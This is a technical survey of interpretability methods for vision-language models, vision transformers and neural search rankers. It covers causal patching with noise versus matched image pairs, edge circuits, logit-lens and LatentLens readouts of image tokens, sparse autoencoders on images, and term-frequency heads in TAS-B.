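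Palit and colleagues varied the noise strength from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, because weak noise left little to restore and strong noise made restoration impossible. At a few strengths the average recovery score was negative, and they said the role of the noise was still unclear. They did not try any other kind of corruption, so they did not test the assumption that the corrupted input is normal for the model.

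### Pairs of photographs

After leading the BLIP study, Vedant Palit worked on a method to replace the noise. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of photographs from datasets that already label what is in each picture. One contains photographs labelled by subject, verb and object, such as "puppy, lying, grass" and "goat, lying, grass". Another shows the same kind of object in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings. The third contains faces showing different emotions.

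The model had to choose between two answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?". The clean run used a photograph that matched one answer, and the corrupted run used a photograph that matched the other. For comparison, the researchers also corrupted the text by keeping the photograph and replacing both answers with wrong ones with the same number of tokens.

When the researchers corrupted BLIP's images with noise, only the last multilayer perceptron stood out, much as in the earlier study. When they used paired photographs instead, the middle layers mattered too. They also made some pairs by repainting part of a photograph with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the results were similar to those from the existing pairs. The idea that BLIP makes little use of the picture until its last layer therefore seems to come from the noise.

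Patching with these pairs also identified three cross-attention heads in BLIP that had unusually large effects in all three datasets. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe one of them, in layer 3, as an object detector because its attention map links words to the matching part of the picture. Patching shows that the head affects the answer, but the label "object detector" is based on its attention map. Some of the brightest spots on BLIP's maps fall on uninformative background, like those that Darcet and colleagues found in vision transformers.

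The researchers also studied LLaVA, which puts image and text tokens into a single sequence, and found that the effect of restoring activations depended on the token position. Restoring individual attention heads at the word for the right answer changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, while restoring them at the marker that opens the assistant's turn changed it by as much as 0.4.

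These image pairs are less closely matched than pairs of sentences. The puppy and the goat come from separate photographs, so the grass, lighting and camera angle differ too. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders are not very sensitive to such differences. The repainted photographs give this some support, because they keep much more of the background the same and led to similar results. However, the generator sometimes added flaws such as extra fingers.

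The animals also occupy different image patches, but the researchers restored activations at text tokens, which lined up because the question was the same in both runs. The test therefore requires only the text positions to correspond. It can show when information from the image reaches the text, but not which image positions it came from.

The results also cover only questions that BLIP answered correctly, 500 from each dataset. BLIP was right on 16.1% of the questions about subjects, verbs and objects, 44.6% of those about states and 66.1% of those about emotions. The results for subjects, verbs and objects therefore describe what BLIP does when it succeeds at a task it usually fails.

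Nobody has independently established which layers BLIP uses, so it is hard to say which corruption gives the right answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues support their method by noting that it highlights middle layers, as studies of language models often do. This is weak evidence, because BLIP might work differently. The agreement between existing and repainted pairs is better evidence. Golovanevsky and colleagues also say that Zhang and Nanda demonstrated that noise can lead to "illusory" results, but Zhang and Nanda only called this conceivable.

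### Other ways to corrupt an image

Some researchers still use noise despite the case against it. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds it to all image tokens at three standard deviations, enough to reduce the model's accuracy to chance. The researchers wrote a patching adapter for each of four model families, because some models put image vectors directly into the text sequence while others use separate cross-attention layers.

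*V-SEAM* (2025) measures how far a corruption moves an image from the original by encoding both versions with CLIP's image encoder and computing the cosine similarity of the results. In one set of comparisons, the similarity fell from 0.88 with the weakest noise to 0.34 with the strongest. However, a corrupted image can score as similar to the original and still be unlike anything in the model's training data.

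Some tasks supply natural pairs of images. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses questions whose answer is "left" or "right" and flips the picture horizontally, which reverses the answer and keeps the scene about equally difficult. It includes only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images. The flip moves every object to the other side, so positions in the two images do not correspond unless the researcher mirrors them as well.

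*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same picture in both runs and changes only the prompt. The picture shows an object in an unusual colour. One prompt calls for the colour in the picture, and the other calls for the colour the object usually has. Copying activations between the runs can show which components determine whether the model relies on the picture or on its prior knowledge. It can't show how the model recognises the colour, because the picture doesn't change.

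Another way to handle visual information spread over many image patches is to replace the activations at every position at once. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), researchers took the activations at one layer for a picture with normal colours and copied them over the whole sequence for a picture with altered colours. The answers changed to the usual colour. But replacing the entire residual stream at one layer gives all later layers exactly what they received in the other run, so the next word has to change with it. The result therefore reveals little about where the relevant information is.

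A small edit can also be too weak. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) followed Zhang and Nanda's advice in using an edited copy of the same image instead of noise. Turning the image grey lowered the paper's measure of how often the image prevails from 0.78 to 0.69 in one model. A gap that small can make recovery scores unstable.

The most direct recent comparison is more favorable to noise than the BLIP results were. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) studies how three models judge whether a scene is safe, and locates the layer in each at which the final token's state begins to carry the verdict. These were layers 44, 18 and 26 with closely matched pairs of images, and layers 45, 19 and 24 with noise on all image tokens.

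That agreement covers only the runs in which noise changed the verdict, and the models had judged only 28, 15 and 23 of the matched pairs correctly. The test also restored the final token, where information has to arrive before the model can answer. Noise may be good enough to find the layer where a verdict arrives but still distort a search for the individual components that produced it. The choice of corruption changed the conclusion for BLIP's multilayer perceptrons, so a researcher who uses noise on another model would need to check it against matched pairs on that model too.

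### Edges in a vision transformer

Most of these studies score one layer or component at a time, so they do not show which components pass information to which others. In language models, researchers often describe a circuit by its edges, the connections between components. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to vision transformers, where earlier circuits had mostly consisted of neurons, channels or features.

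Their definition relies on the additive residual stream, because a researcher can replace one term of the sum and keep the rest. If r(u) is what component u writes for the original image, and r̃(u) is what it writes for the corrupted one, the input to a later component v is

in(v) = Σ [i(u,v) · r(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · r̃(u)]

where i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Suppose three earlier components write 2, 1 and 3 for the original image and 0, 1 and −1 for the corrupted one. The sum is 6 on the original image and 0 on the corrupted one. If only the first edge belongs to the circuit, v receives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. A component can send its original output along one edge and its corrupted output along another, which ordinary patching of whole components does not allow.

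Żukowska and colleagues gave all the heads in a layer one shared input to keep the number of edges manageable. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads then has 2,041 possible edges (870 into attention layers, 1,014 into multilayer perceptrons and 157 into the output), compared with 11,611 if each head had a separate input. The search tries removing one edge at a time and leaves it out if the logit difference for the target class hardly changes.

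The corrupted images came from a dataset whose makers had cut the main object out of each photograph and filled the hole with plausible background. A picture of a zebra on a plain becomes a picture of the plain. This adapts two assumptions to images, that the original and corrupted versions differ mainly in the object and that the background stays in the same image patches. A circuit is also less likely to include edges that only respond to the background, since those carry nearly the same signal in both runs.

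However, each pair compares an image of a zebra with the same image without the zebra, rather than with a horse in its place, so the circuit may include general machinery for recognising animals. Consistent with this, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. The researchers did not compare filled-in images with noise or any other corruption, so it is unclear from the study how much the circuits depend on the type of corruption.

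### How faithful the circuits are

Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the network performs nearly as well when only the circuit's edges carry signals from the original image. They selected edges using the logit difference but measured faithfulness by classification accuracy, to avoid evaluating circuits with the same metric used to find them. For each class, they started with 128 images that the network classified correctly.

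They compared their method with two from language research. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect from gradients instead of testing it. A variant, EAP-IG, combines gradients from several points between the corrupted and original activations. On ViT-B, a standard image classifier, the new method kept nearly all the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200 by the count above. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. The results on OpenCLIP followed the same pattern.

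The gradient methods may be less accurate here because the output does not change in proportion to the activations, which is also why attribution patching failed on one of Wulff and Cangelosi's robot models. Testing every edge does not rely on that proportionality, but it takes much more computation. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each class, aiming to keep over 80% of performance with as few edges as possible.

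Accuracy on a single class is a fairly easy test, because a circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would score 100% on photographs of zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly addressed this weakness by combining the circuits for two classes, and found that the combined circuit could tell the classes apart without further training.

They also repeated the search 20 times per class with different sets of images. The resulting circuits had a Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 edges each share about 165. Edges from attention heads varied the most. The researchers see this as a sign that the network has several ways of doing the same thing, but they note that small random differences early in the search can compound, so part of the variation may come from the method. Larger sets of images gave more consistent circuits.

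Intervening on a circuit is a better test of what it does. The researchers took photographs with a misleading word written on them and the same photographs without it. These pairs are about as close as photographs get to matched pairs of sentences, since only the lettering differs. The researchers found the circuits in OpenCLIP that carried the effect of the word, then subtracted the direction associated with it along the edges of those circuits.

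| Writing on the image | Classified as the written word (%) | Accuracy with writing (%) | Accuracy without writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The first column is less impressive than it looks because the researchers report results at the intervention strength that cut the attack's success by about 90%. The informative result is that this intervention reduced accuracy only slightly, except when the words were around the border. The same intervention on an equal number of edges outside the circuit did not reduce the attack's success until the model's general performance had broken down.

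The control mattered more in a second experiment, where the researchers used circuits for weapons to reduce how often OpenCLIP matched harmless pictures to captions containing dangerous words. The rate fell from 11.68% to about 5%, but intervening on random edges also lowered it to about 9%. Roughly two fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on finding the right circuit.

### Circuits without positions

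An edge in these circuits covers all image positions, so the circuit does not show which part of the picture a signal came from. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) explicitly makes the same tradeoff. It trains sparse autoencoders on every layer and traces connections between features instead of heads. Tracing each feature at each of several hundred image patches would produce circuits too large to read, so it averages every feature over the whole picture.

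They also removed features without using a corrupted image, by setting each one to its median value across the dataset. This avoids having to find a pair of images, although a combination of median values may not match any real picture. Their faithfulness score is 0% for an empty circuit and 100% for the full model, and they averaged it over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit made of features | ViT (%) | DINOv2 (%) | CLIP (%) |
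|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Their method, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Their method, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the correction adjusts the backward pass. It made a large difference in all three networks, which is further evidence that gradient shortcuts from language research need to be checked on images.

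Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) also averaged over image patches in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They used icons with little background to trace how CLIP and DINO get from concrete features such as fire to an abstract concept such as "angry". The models processed icons with the word written on them through a different route. Averaging is less of a problem with simple icons, which usually show one thing, but the same circuit might be harder to recover from a busy photograph.

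### Whether patching carries over to multimodal models

Before most of this work appeared, Agarwal (2025) argued in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that the assumptions behind patching "do not yet transfer" to models that combine several kinds of input. He gave three reasons. Such models often join different types of network, so they may have no shared unit to patch. The layers that combine the inputs entangle them, so changing one input can unpredictably affect the joint representation. And one kind of input may influence another through pathways too widely distributed to form anything like a circuit.

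The first reason describes extra work more than a barrier. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* used four adapters because the same test needs different code for different models, but one team was able to write them all. The BLIP results give the second reason some support, since the corruption method changed which layers seemed important. But *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* identified nearly the same layers with noise as with image pairs.

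The third is harder to settle. Golovanevsky and colleagues found individual attention heads that consistently affected answers across tasks in both BLIP and LLaVA, which counts against the idea that the influence is always too diffuse to locate. The edge circuits are more complete and have been tested for faithfulness, but they lie inside image encoders. OpenCLIP encodes an image and a caption separately before comparing them, so no layer in its image circuits combines the two. These circuits show that edge patching works on images, but they don't show that it can trace reasoning across images and text.

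Agarwal did not test patching. His supporting experiment applies the logit lens to a model that combines graphs with text, which concerns a separate assumption, that researchers can read non-text tokens as words. His statement is too strong as a general claim given the current evidence, but it fits cases where researchers copy a language procedure unchanged. The more convincing image studies all had to construct new pairs, restore activations at text positions, or give up on locating information within the picture.

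## Vocabulary readouts and sparse autoencoders applied to image tokens

Causal patching can show that information about an animal reaches a certain layer, but it doesn't show what the vectors there represent. The logit lens lets researchers read such vectors as words, but even in some text models, the output vocabulary does not fit the intermediate vectors. Image tokens are harder to read this way because nobody trained them to stand for words.

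### What the logit lens needs

A language model's final matrix W contains one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. To score the next token, the model takes the dot product of each of these with the vector h from the last layer. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer l:

scores = W h(l)

Suppose h is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three words, "dog" (2, 0), "grass" (0, 2) and "bank" (−1, 1). The scores are 4, 2 and −1, so the lens lists "dog" first. The lens would also rank the words for a vector of random numbers, so the ranking means little until someone checks it against the input.

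An image encoder such as CLIP or DINO has no matrix of this kind. Neither network ends by choosing from a list, since CLIP matches pictures with captions and DINO matches the outputs of two copies of itself. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, add that image patches have no standard dictionary at the input either. Researchers usually interpret these encoders' outputs by cosine similarity or by generating a picture from them. (Speech encoders have a similar gap, which the Encoder Lens fills with the recogniser's own decoder.)

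Image classifiers are an exception, because their final matrix has a row for each named class. In 2024, Sonia Joseph and Neel Nanda applied this matrix to a classifier's intermediate vectors. In late layers, the vectors at an object's position tended to align with the row for that object's class, although the classifier had been trained only to label whole images.

### Reading image tokens in LLaVA

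A vision-language model such as LLaVA does have a vocabulary. Its image encoder, a version of CLIP, turns the picture into 576 vectors. A small network called an adapter converts them into vectors the language model can take as input, and the language model processes them together with the question. Each image token then has its own residual stream, to which a researcher can apply the lens. But LLaVA was never trained to predict words at those positions.

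Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tried the lens anyway and were surprised that it worked. On 170 photographs with a fairly large object, they measured the share of the object's image tokens that had the object's name as their top word. The share averaged 23.7% in the best layer for each photograph, which was usually around layer 26 of 33. For a small version of another model, Qwen2-VL, the figure was 6.5%.

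Choosing the best layer for each photograph makes these figures look better than a fixed layer would. But the test is strict, because it gives no credit for related words. At one spot on a patterned sweater, the lens produced "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", which describes that spot better than "sweater" does.

Despite the low percentages, the other tokens can still contain information about the object. In a separate experiment, Neo and colleagues replaced image tokens with an average token before they entered the language model. When they replaced the tokens covering an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 in all, LLaVA stopped mentioning 72% of the objects it had named. Replacing 40 random tokens removed only 2%, and replacing the few high-norm tokens removed 5%. The object's identity was therefore in its own tokens at the input, where the lens can hardly read it.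 The two experiments used different photographs, with much smaller objects in the second, so the percentages can't be compared directly.

The lens can also produce words that don't come from the token. In a picture of apples, numbers that might be a count appeared at background positions. Replacing those tokens neither removed the numbers nor changed the model's description. Neo and colleagues suspect that the language model's own processing produced the numbers.

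### Comparing image tokens with words in context

The logit lens compares every vector with the same fixed list of word pieces. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, replaced that list with vectors for words in context:

1. They ran almost 3 million short picture descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model.
2. At eight layers, they stored the vectors for the words, keeping up to 20 examples of each vocabulary entry.
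3. For each image token, they found the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, from any of those layers.

If the closest vector comes from "clocks" in that description, the token's label is "clocks", with the rest of the phrase as context.

To score the results, GPT-5 received the picture with a box around the token's area and classified whether any of the five words was related to it. Its classifications matched the researchers' in 84% of 1,020 cases. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers tested, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens. The figure was 24% with the logit lens and 32% with a third method, which compares tokens with the model's input word vectors.

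This standard is far more lenient than Neo and colleagues' test. A token counts as interpretable if one word in five is related to the picture, even if that word describes something elsewhere in it. The descriptions are also full of visual words, whereas the logit lens draws on a vocabulary that includes computer code and many languages. Some of LatentLens's advantage might therefore come from its word list, but a check during training suggests that most of it does not. With the same word list, 12% of one model's tokens were interpretable after 100 steps of training the adapter, and 71% were by the end. The 12% is a rough baseline for an untrained adapter, and the score reflected learning in this model, as assumed.

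The logit lens's vocabulary assumption failed in early layers but held reasonably well in the late layers of some models. In the early layers of all nine models that the researchers trained themselves, fewer than 25% of image tokens were interpretable with the logit lens. In models built on the language model OLMo, the figure was 60–80% at layers 24 and 30. LatentLens adapts this assumption by changing what the vectors are compared with.

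The tuned lens, which rescued some text models, did not help here.

| Image encoder and language model | LatentLens (%) | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with OLMo-7B | 72.3 | 34.3 | 25.2 |
| SigLIP with Qwen2-7B | 74.3 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| DINOv2 with LLaMA3-8B | 77.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| SigLIP with LLaMA3-8B | 62.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 |

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from an earlier layer. At an image position, that output is a guess at the next word that training never scored, so it is probably a poor target. In a picture of printed text, one image token clearly contained the word "couch". LatentLens gave that word, but the logit lens gave plausible continuations of it, "potato" or "es".

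Krojer and colleagues also found that when image tokens enter the language model, they already resemble its middle-layer representations of text, often those from layer 8 or 16. This helps explain why comparing image tokens with the input word vectors works poorly for many models.

LatentLens performed poorly on two larger vision-language models, where only 33–35% of image tokens were interpretable on average. In November 2026 the researchers traced the largest drops to "hub neighbours", a few text vectors that were the closest match for most image tokens regardless of the picture. After they rescaled each dimension by its own mean and spread, separately for images and text, 50–80% of tokens were interpretable at each layer. The tokens had not changed, so the low scores had come from the similarity measure.

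The adapter's training task affects how readable the tokens are. When the researchers trained the adapter on identifying whether a named object was in the top or bottom half of the picture, instead of on captioning, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points. The remaining interpretable tokens mostly matched generic words such as "upper" and "background". The model still has to find the named object, so its tokens may well identify objects in a form that doesn't resemble text.

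### An assumption accepted without a test

In an appendix, Benno Krojer writes that the project lost months because the team believed what several papers had suggested, that image tokens do not resemble any words when they enter a language model. Neo and colleagues also treated this as established, citing two earlier studies.

Krojer's team began in December 2024. They first assumed, without checking, that images and text must occupy separate regions of the model's vector space, and looked for mathematical ways to connect them. They then built artificial pictures out of coloured squares, expecting such simple images to produce clear colour words, but found fewer readable tokens than they later found in ordinary photographs. They also ran causal patching experiments on these models.

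Around July 2025, Krojer and colleagues looked up the nearest input word vectors for tokens from natural images. In the first model they tried, OLMo with CLIP, 40–60% of the tokens were interpretable. Krojer writes that they should have run this test on several models "from day one". The test needed no new method. Its results varied so much between language models that a study of one or two could easily have supported the opposite conclusion.

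The assumption that the words the researchers found influence the model's behaviour also remains untested. A reviewer asked how they knew this, and Krojer's published answer is "we don't". The team had tried deleting the more and the less interpretable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some models behaved oddly and the team left the results out. Captioning scores give some reason for caution, because models with DINOv2 had tokens about as readable as the others, but their captions scored between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for CLIP and SigLIP.

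### A graph language model

Agarwal applied the logit lens to a model that reads graphs, as part of his argument against using language-model methods on multimodal models. The model had to name the subject of a paper in Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. A graph neural network encoded the paper and its links, and a trained projection turned the result into a fixed number of tokens for the language model Phi-3.5.

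In Agarwal's example, where the correct answer was "theory", the words the lens produced at text positions changed from layer to layer, as they usually do. At graph positions they stayed almost the same and gave no useful description. He concludes that the lens does not apply to such models, because they are never trained to predict a next token at graph positions.

That explanation can't be complete, because LLaVA's training also leaves out next-token prediction at image positions, and the lens still partly works at those positions. The unchanging words are also weak evidence, because Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens change much less than text tokens across the layers of a frozen language model, and that most of those image tokens could be read with a different tool.

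The vocabulary assumption failed in this example, but the experiment can't show whether the graph tokens lacked information about the subject. Agarwal gives an example of the failure but doesn't count how often it occurs. A researcher could find out what the tokens contain by training a probe on them, comparing them with text in context, or replacing them and checking whether the model's output still names the right subject.

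### Sparse autoencoders on images

A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary, so it doesn't need an output vocabulary. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the autoencoder tries to separate these into individual features. It turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

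x̂ = W₂z + b₁

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. A top-K version instead keeps only the K strongest features.

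Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 of these networks for vision models in Prisma, their toolkit. Each one for CLIP expands 768 numbers into 49,152 possible features. For an accurate copy, CLIP needed about 500 or more active features per image patch, while published autoencoders for GPT-2 Small use between 12 and 74 per token. A description with 500 parts is hard for anyone to read. The researchers suggest four explanations:

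- *Images contain more information.* A square of pixels may hold more than a word piece does, and visual content may not follow the steep frequency pattern of words, in which a few are very common and most are rare.
- *Image patches are large.* This version of CLIP divides a picture into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can take 1,024 tokens. Spreading the same features over 20 times as many positions would leave about 25 for each.
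- *Some tokens have special roles.* The class token gathers information about the whole picture and needs more features in later layers.
- *The training methods come from language.* Methods designed for images might need fewer features.

The second explanation generously assumes that one picture is equivalent to 1,024 tokens of text, but comparing encoders with different patch sizes could test it. Joseph and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on the class token in CLIP's last four layers, and their measurements for that token favour the fourth explanation.

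| Layer (0–11) | Active features, standard | Variance explained, standard (%) | Variance explained, top-K with 64 features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 623 | 76 | 87 |
| 9 | 522 | 74 | 85 |
| 10 | 534 | 74 | 86 |
| 11 | 386 | 65 | 84 |

The top-K version explained more of the variance with far fewer features, so much of the high feature count at these layers came from the autoencoder and its settings. It remains unclear whether the same is true for ordinary image patches. The researchers also report that features in their top-K versions still mixed several meanings.

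They also replaced CLIP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and ran the rest of the network. At some layers the loss fell, although an imperfect reconstruction would be expected to raise it. The largest drop for the top-K class-token version was at layer 11, from 6.7622 to 6.7578. Setting that layer's activations to zero raised the loss to 6.9086. In DINO, using the reconstructions at layer 7 lowered the loss from 1.8854 to 1.8694, while zeroing the activations raised it to 7.1694.

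Joseph and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may remove noise, but they do not settle on a mechanism. The drops in loss are small, about 3% of the gap between the intact and zeroed network for CLIP and 0.3% for DINO. CLIP's figures are hard to interpret because the intact network's loss is barely below 6.908, or ln(1,000), the loss from guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even though CLIP classifies pictures well. The measure probably compresses the differences between classes, and a slightly lower loss need not mean more correct answers. A faithful copy would leave the loss unchanged, so an improvement is also a sign that the copy differs from the original in a way that affects the output.

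### Borrowing labels from a language model

The features of a vision autoencoder have no labels, so someone has to look at the pictures that activate each one and decide whether it stands for dogs, a breed or an action. Language models already have autoencoders with labelled features, so in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make image tokens fit those autoencoders.

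Only the linear projection that connects the image encoder to the language model was trained, while the encoder, the language model and its autoencoders were frozen. The training loss combined the usual loss for predicting text with the text autoencoders' error in reconstructing the image tokens in the first five layers. The projection was therefore trained to produce tokens that were useful to the language model and made up of features found in text.

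For each picture and layer, another language model checked whether any of the three strongest features had a label that described something visible. With the encoder DINOv2 and the language model Gemma-2-2B, the extra loss roughly tripled the rate of matches. The rate was 0.63 on ordinary photographs and 0.58 on sketches, clip art and other unfamiliar styles.

This method changes the model to suit the tool, so it can't show what image tokens contain in a model trained the usual way. By the autoencoder's measures, without the extra loss, image tokens in the two Gemma models resembled text only in the last layers, and those in LLaMA-3.1-8B never did. Yet Krojer and colleagues could interpret 77% of image tokens in a closely related LLaMA model with the same kind of encoder. The text autoencoder's failure on image tokens in LLaMA without the extra loss is therefore weak evidence that those tokens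 lack recognisable content.

Kravets and colleagues tested whether their model uses the labelled features. At the image patches covering an object, they subtracted a feature's direction to remove the object or added another to replace it. A judge gave 2 points if the model's description changed as intended without inventing details, 1 if it changed but included invented details, and 0 if the edit failed. DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B averaged 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 when trained without the extra loss. But in 49 of the 100 removals, the model described something that was not in the picture. After the researchers subtracted the cat feature from a picture of a cat on a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting there.

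With CLIP instead of DINOv2, the averages were only 0.40 and 0.18. The researchers attribute these low averages to poor localisation. They measured how often the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside a box drawn around the object.

| Image encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
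| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

I-JEPA learns without captions by predicting the content of hidden parts of a picture. Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's scores to its training, which rewards a good summary of the whole picture and does little to make the network keep local detail. But CLIP was frozen in all three combinations, so its output was the same each time, and the score still tripled with Gemma-2-9B. A larger language model could not have recovered information that CLIP had discarded. Neo and colleagues' replacements also showed that LLaVA, which uses CLIP, depends on the tokens at an object's own location.

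CLIP's output must therefore contain more information about location than its score of 0.201 suggests. The measure uses only the strongest token for each feature, and that could be a high-norm token in the background even if the tokens on the object also carry the feature. Repeating the measurement without the high-norm tokens would test this explanation.

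## Causal patching in search ranking models

Search engines rank text, so researchers who study ranking models can again make matched pairs by changing words. But a ranking model gives each document a relevance score instead of predicting the next word, so researchers can't compare logits for "Paris" and "Rome" and need a different measure of a patch's effect.

### Two kinds of ranking model

Most of the ranking models that researchers have patched are transformers derived from BERT. A bi-encoder turns the query into one vector and the document into another, and the score is usually their dot product. A cross-encoder reads the query and the document together as one sequence, so attention can compare their words directly. A small classifier then computes the score from the final vector at the class token.

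A search engine can store a bi-encoder's document vectors in advance, but a cross-encoder has to process every query-document pair from scratch. Engines therefore use cross-encoders mainly to reorder documents that another method has already found, as *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) explains.

Earlier studies of BERT in ranking relied on probes and attention maps. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) describes an example of each. Choi and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's word vectors contain information about how rare each word is, and Qiao and colleagues (2019) found that BERT focuses on exact matches and close paraphrases of query words. Neither result shows that a ranker uses this information to compute its score. The two methods can also give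 conflicting results. In a 2020 study by Zhan and colleagues, document tokens attended heavily to the separator token, which marks where a text ends, but probes found little information about relevance there.

### Pairs from retrieval axioms

Search researchers have written down rules that a sensible ranking should follow, called retrieval axioms. One axiom is that if two documents are equally long, the one that contains a query word more often should score higher. Another is that extra irrelevant words should lower the score. Rosset, Mitra and colleagues (2019) used such rules to train rankers in *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models*. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) used the word-count axiom to make pairs for causal patching in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*.

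They studied TAS-B, a bi-encoder with 6 layers of 12 attention heads. One of their examples has the query "average snowfall nyc" and a document that gives the city's average snowfall. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add the query word "snowfall" to the end of the document. This is the perturbed document.
2. Add the filler word "a" to the end of another copy, so that both have the same length. This is the baseline document.
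3. Run the model on both, record the scores, and store the activations from the perturbed document, which should score higher.
4. Run the baseline document again, overwrite one activation with the stored one, and record the new score.

The measure is the same recovery score as for language models, with relevance scores in place of logit differences. The baseline document replaces the corrupted prompt, and the perturbed document the clean one. In an invented example, the query vector is (2, 1) and the document vector is (3, 1) for the baseline, (4, 1) for the perturbed document and (3.5, 1) in the patched run. The relevance scores are 7, 9 and 8, so the recovery is (8 − 7) / (9 − 7) = 0.5. The measure does not show whether the document would outrank any other document, which is what matters to someone using a search engine.

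Chen and colleagues made such pairs from the top 100 documents for each of about 6,800 queries in MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and short passages. They kept the 100 queries for which the added word changed the scores most. This selection makes the effects of patching easier to see, but the results may not apply to queries for which an extra word hardly changes the scores.

### Heads that respond to repeated words

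In the early layers, the score depended on the activations at the added word and at earlier occurrences of the same word. In the last two layers, the information moved to the class token, which TAS-B uses to compute the document vector.

Chen and colleagues then patched individual attention heads. Four stood out: 0.9 (layer 0, head 9), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Patching in these four heads restored more than the full score difference for the top 10% of documents for each query, but had almost no effect for the bottom 10%. The researchers therefore suggest that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. Removing the heads lowered performance considerably.

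The attention maps suggest that heads 0.9 and 1.6 respond to repeated words, since in both heads the added word attended mainly to other occurrences of itself. TAS-B processes documents without the query, so these heads can't distinguish query words from other repeated words. The query comes in later, through the dot product.

After publication, the researchers found a bug in their plotting code and released a corrected version. The same four heads remained important, though some values were slightly smaller. The researchers no longer claim that the early heads raise the score by more than 75% through the repeated words alone, and they acknowledge that the difference between early and middle heads is now less clear in the patching results.

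### What the filler word changes

The filler word lines up the positions in the two documents and keeps document length from affecting the comparison. But the documents differ in more than how often "snowfall" appears, because one ends in that word and the other in a stray "a". The score difference is therefore the effect of adding "snowfall" minus the effect of adding "a". Attention in TAS-B runs in both directions, so either word also changes the vectors at all the positions before it.

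Chen and colleagues chose "a" as a filler word with minimal impact on the score, but report no comparison with other fillers. They acknowledge that the documents are somewhat unnatural, but say a qualitative check with terms in a more natural context found no significant difference. They adapted the matched-pair assumption to search but did not properly test whether each pair differed in only one property.

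Two replications provide some of the missing evidence. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) found that adding a single filler word did not consistently lower the score, nor did adding "guantanamo", which appeared in none of their queries or documents. One filler word may therefore lower the score only slightly on average, although the heads could still respond to it.

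In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, van Marken and Petcu (2025) found that the original code put the filler in a different place from the one the original paper described, which broke the assumption that positions correspond. When they corrected this, head 3.8 no longer stood out, and more of the effect came from the added word and less from its earlier occurrences.

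| Test on TAS-B | Heads that clearly raised the score |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, word added at the end | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 |
| Savolainen and colleagues, word added at the end | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 |
| van Marken and Petcu, filler moved to the right place | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 |
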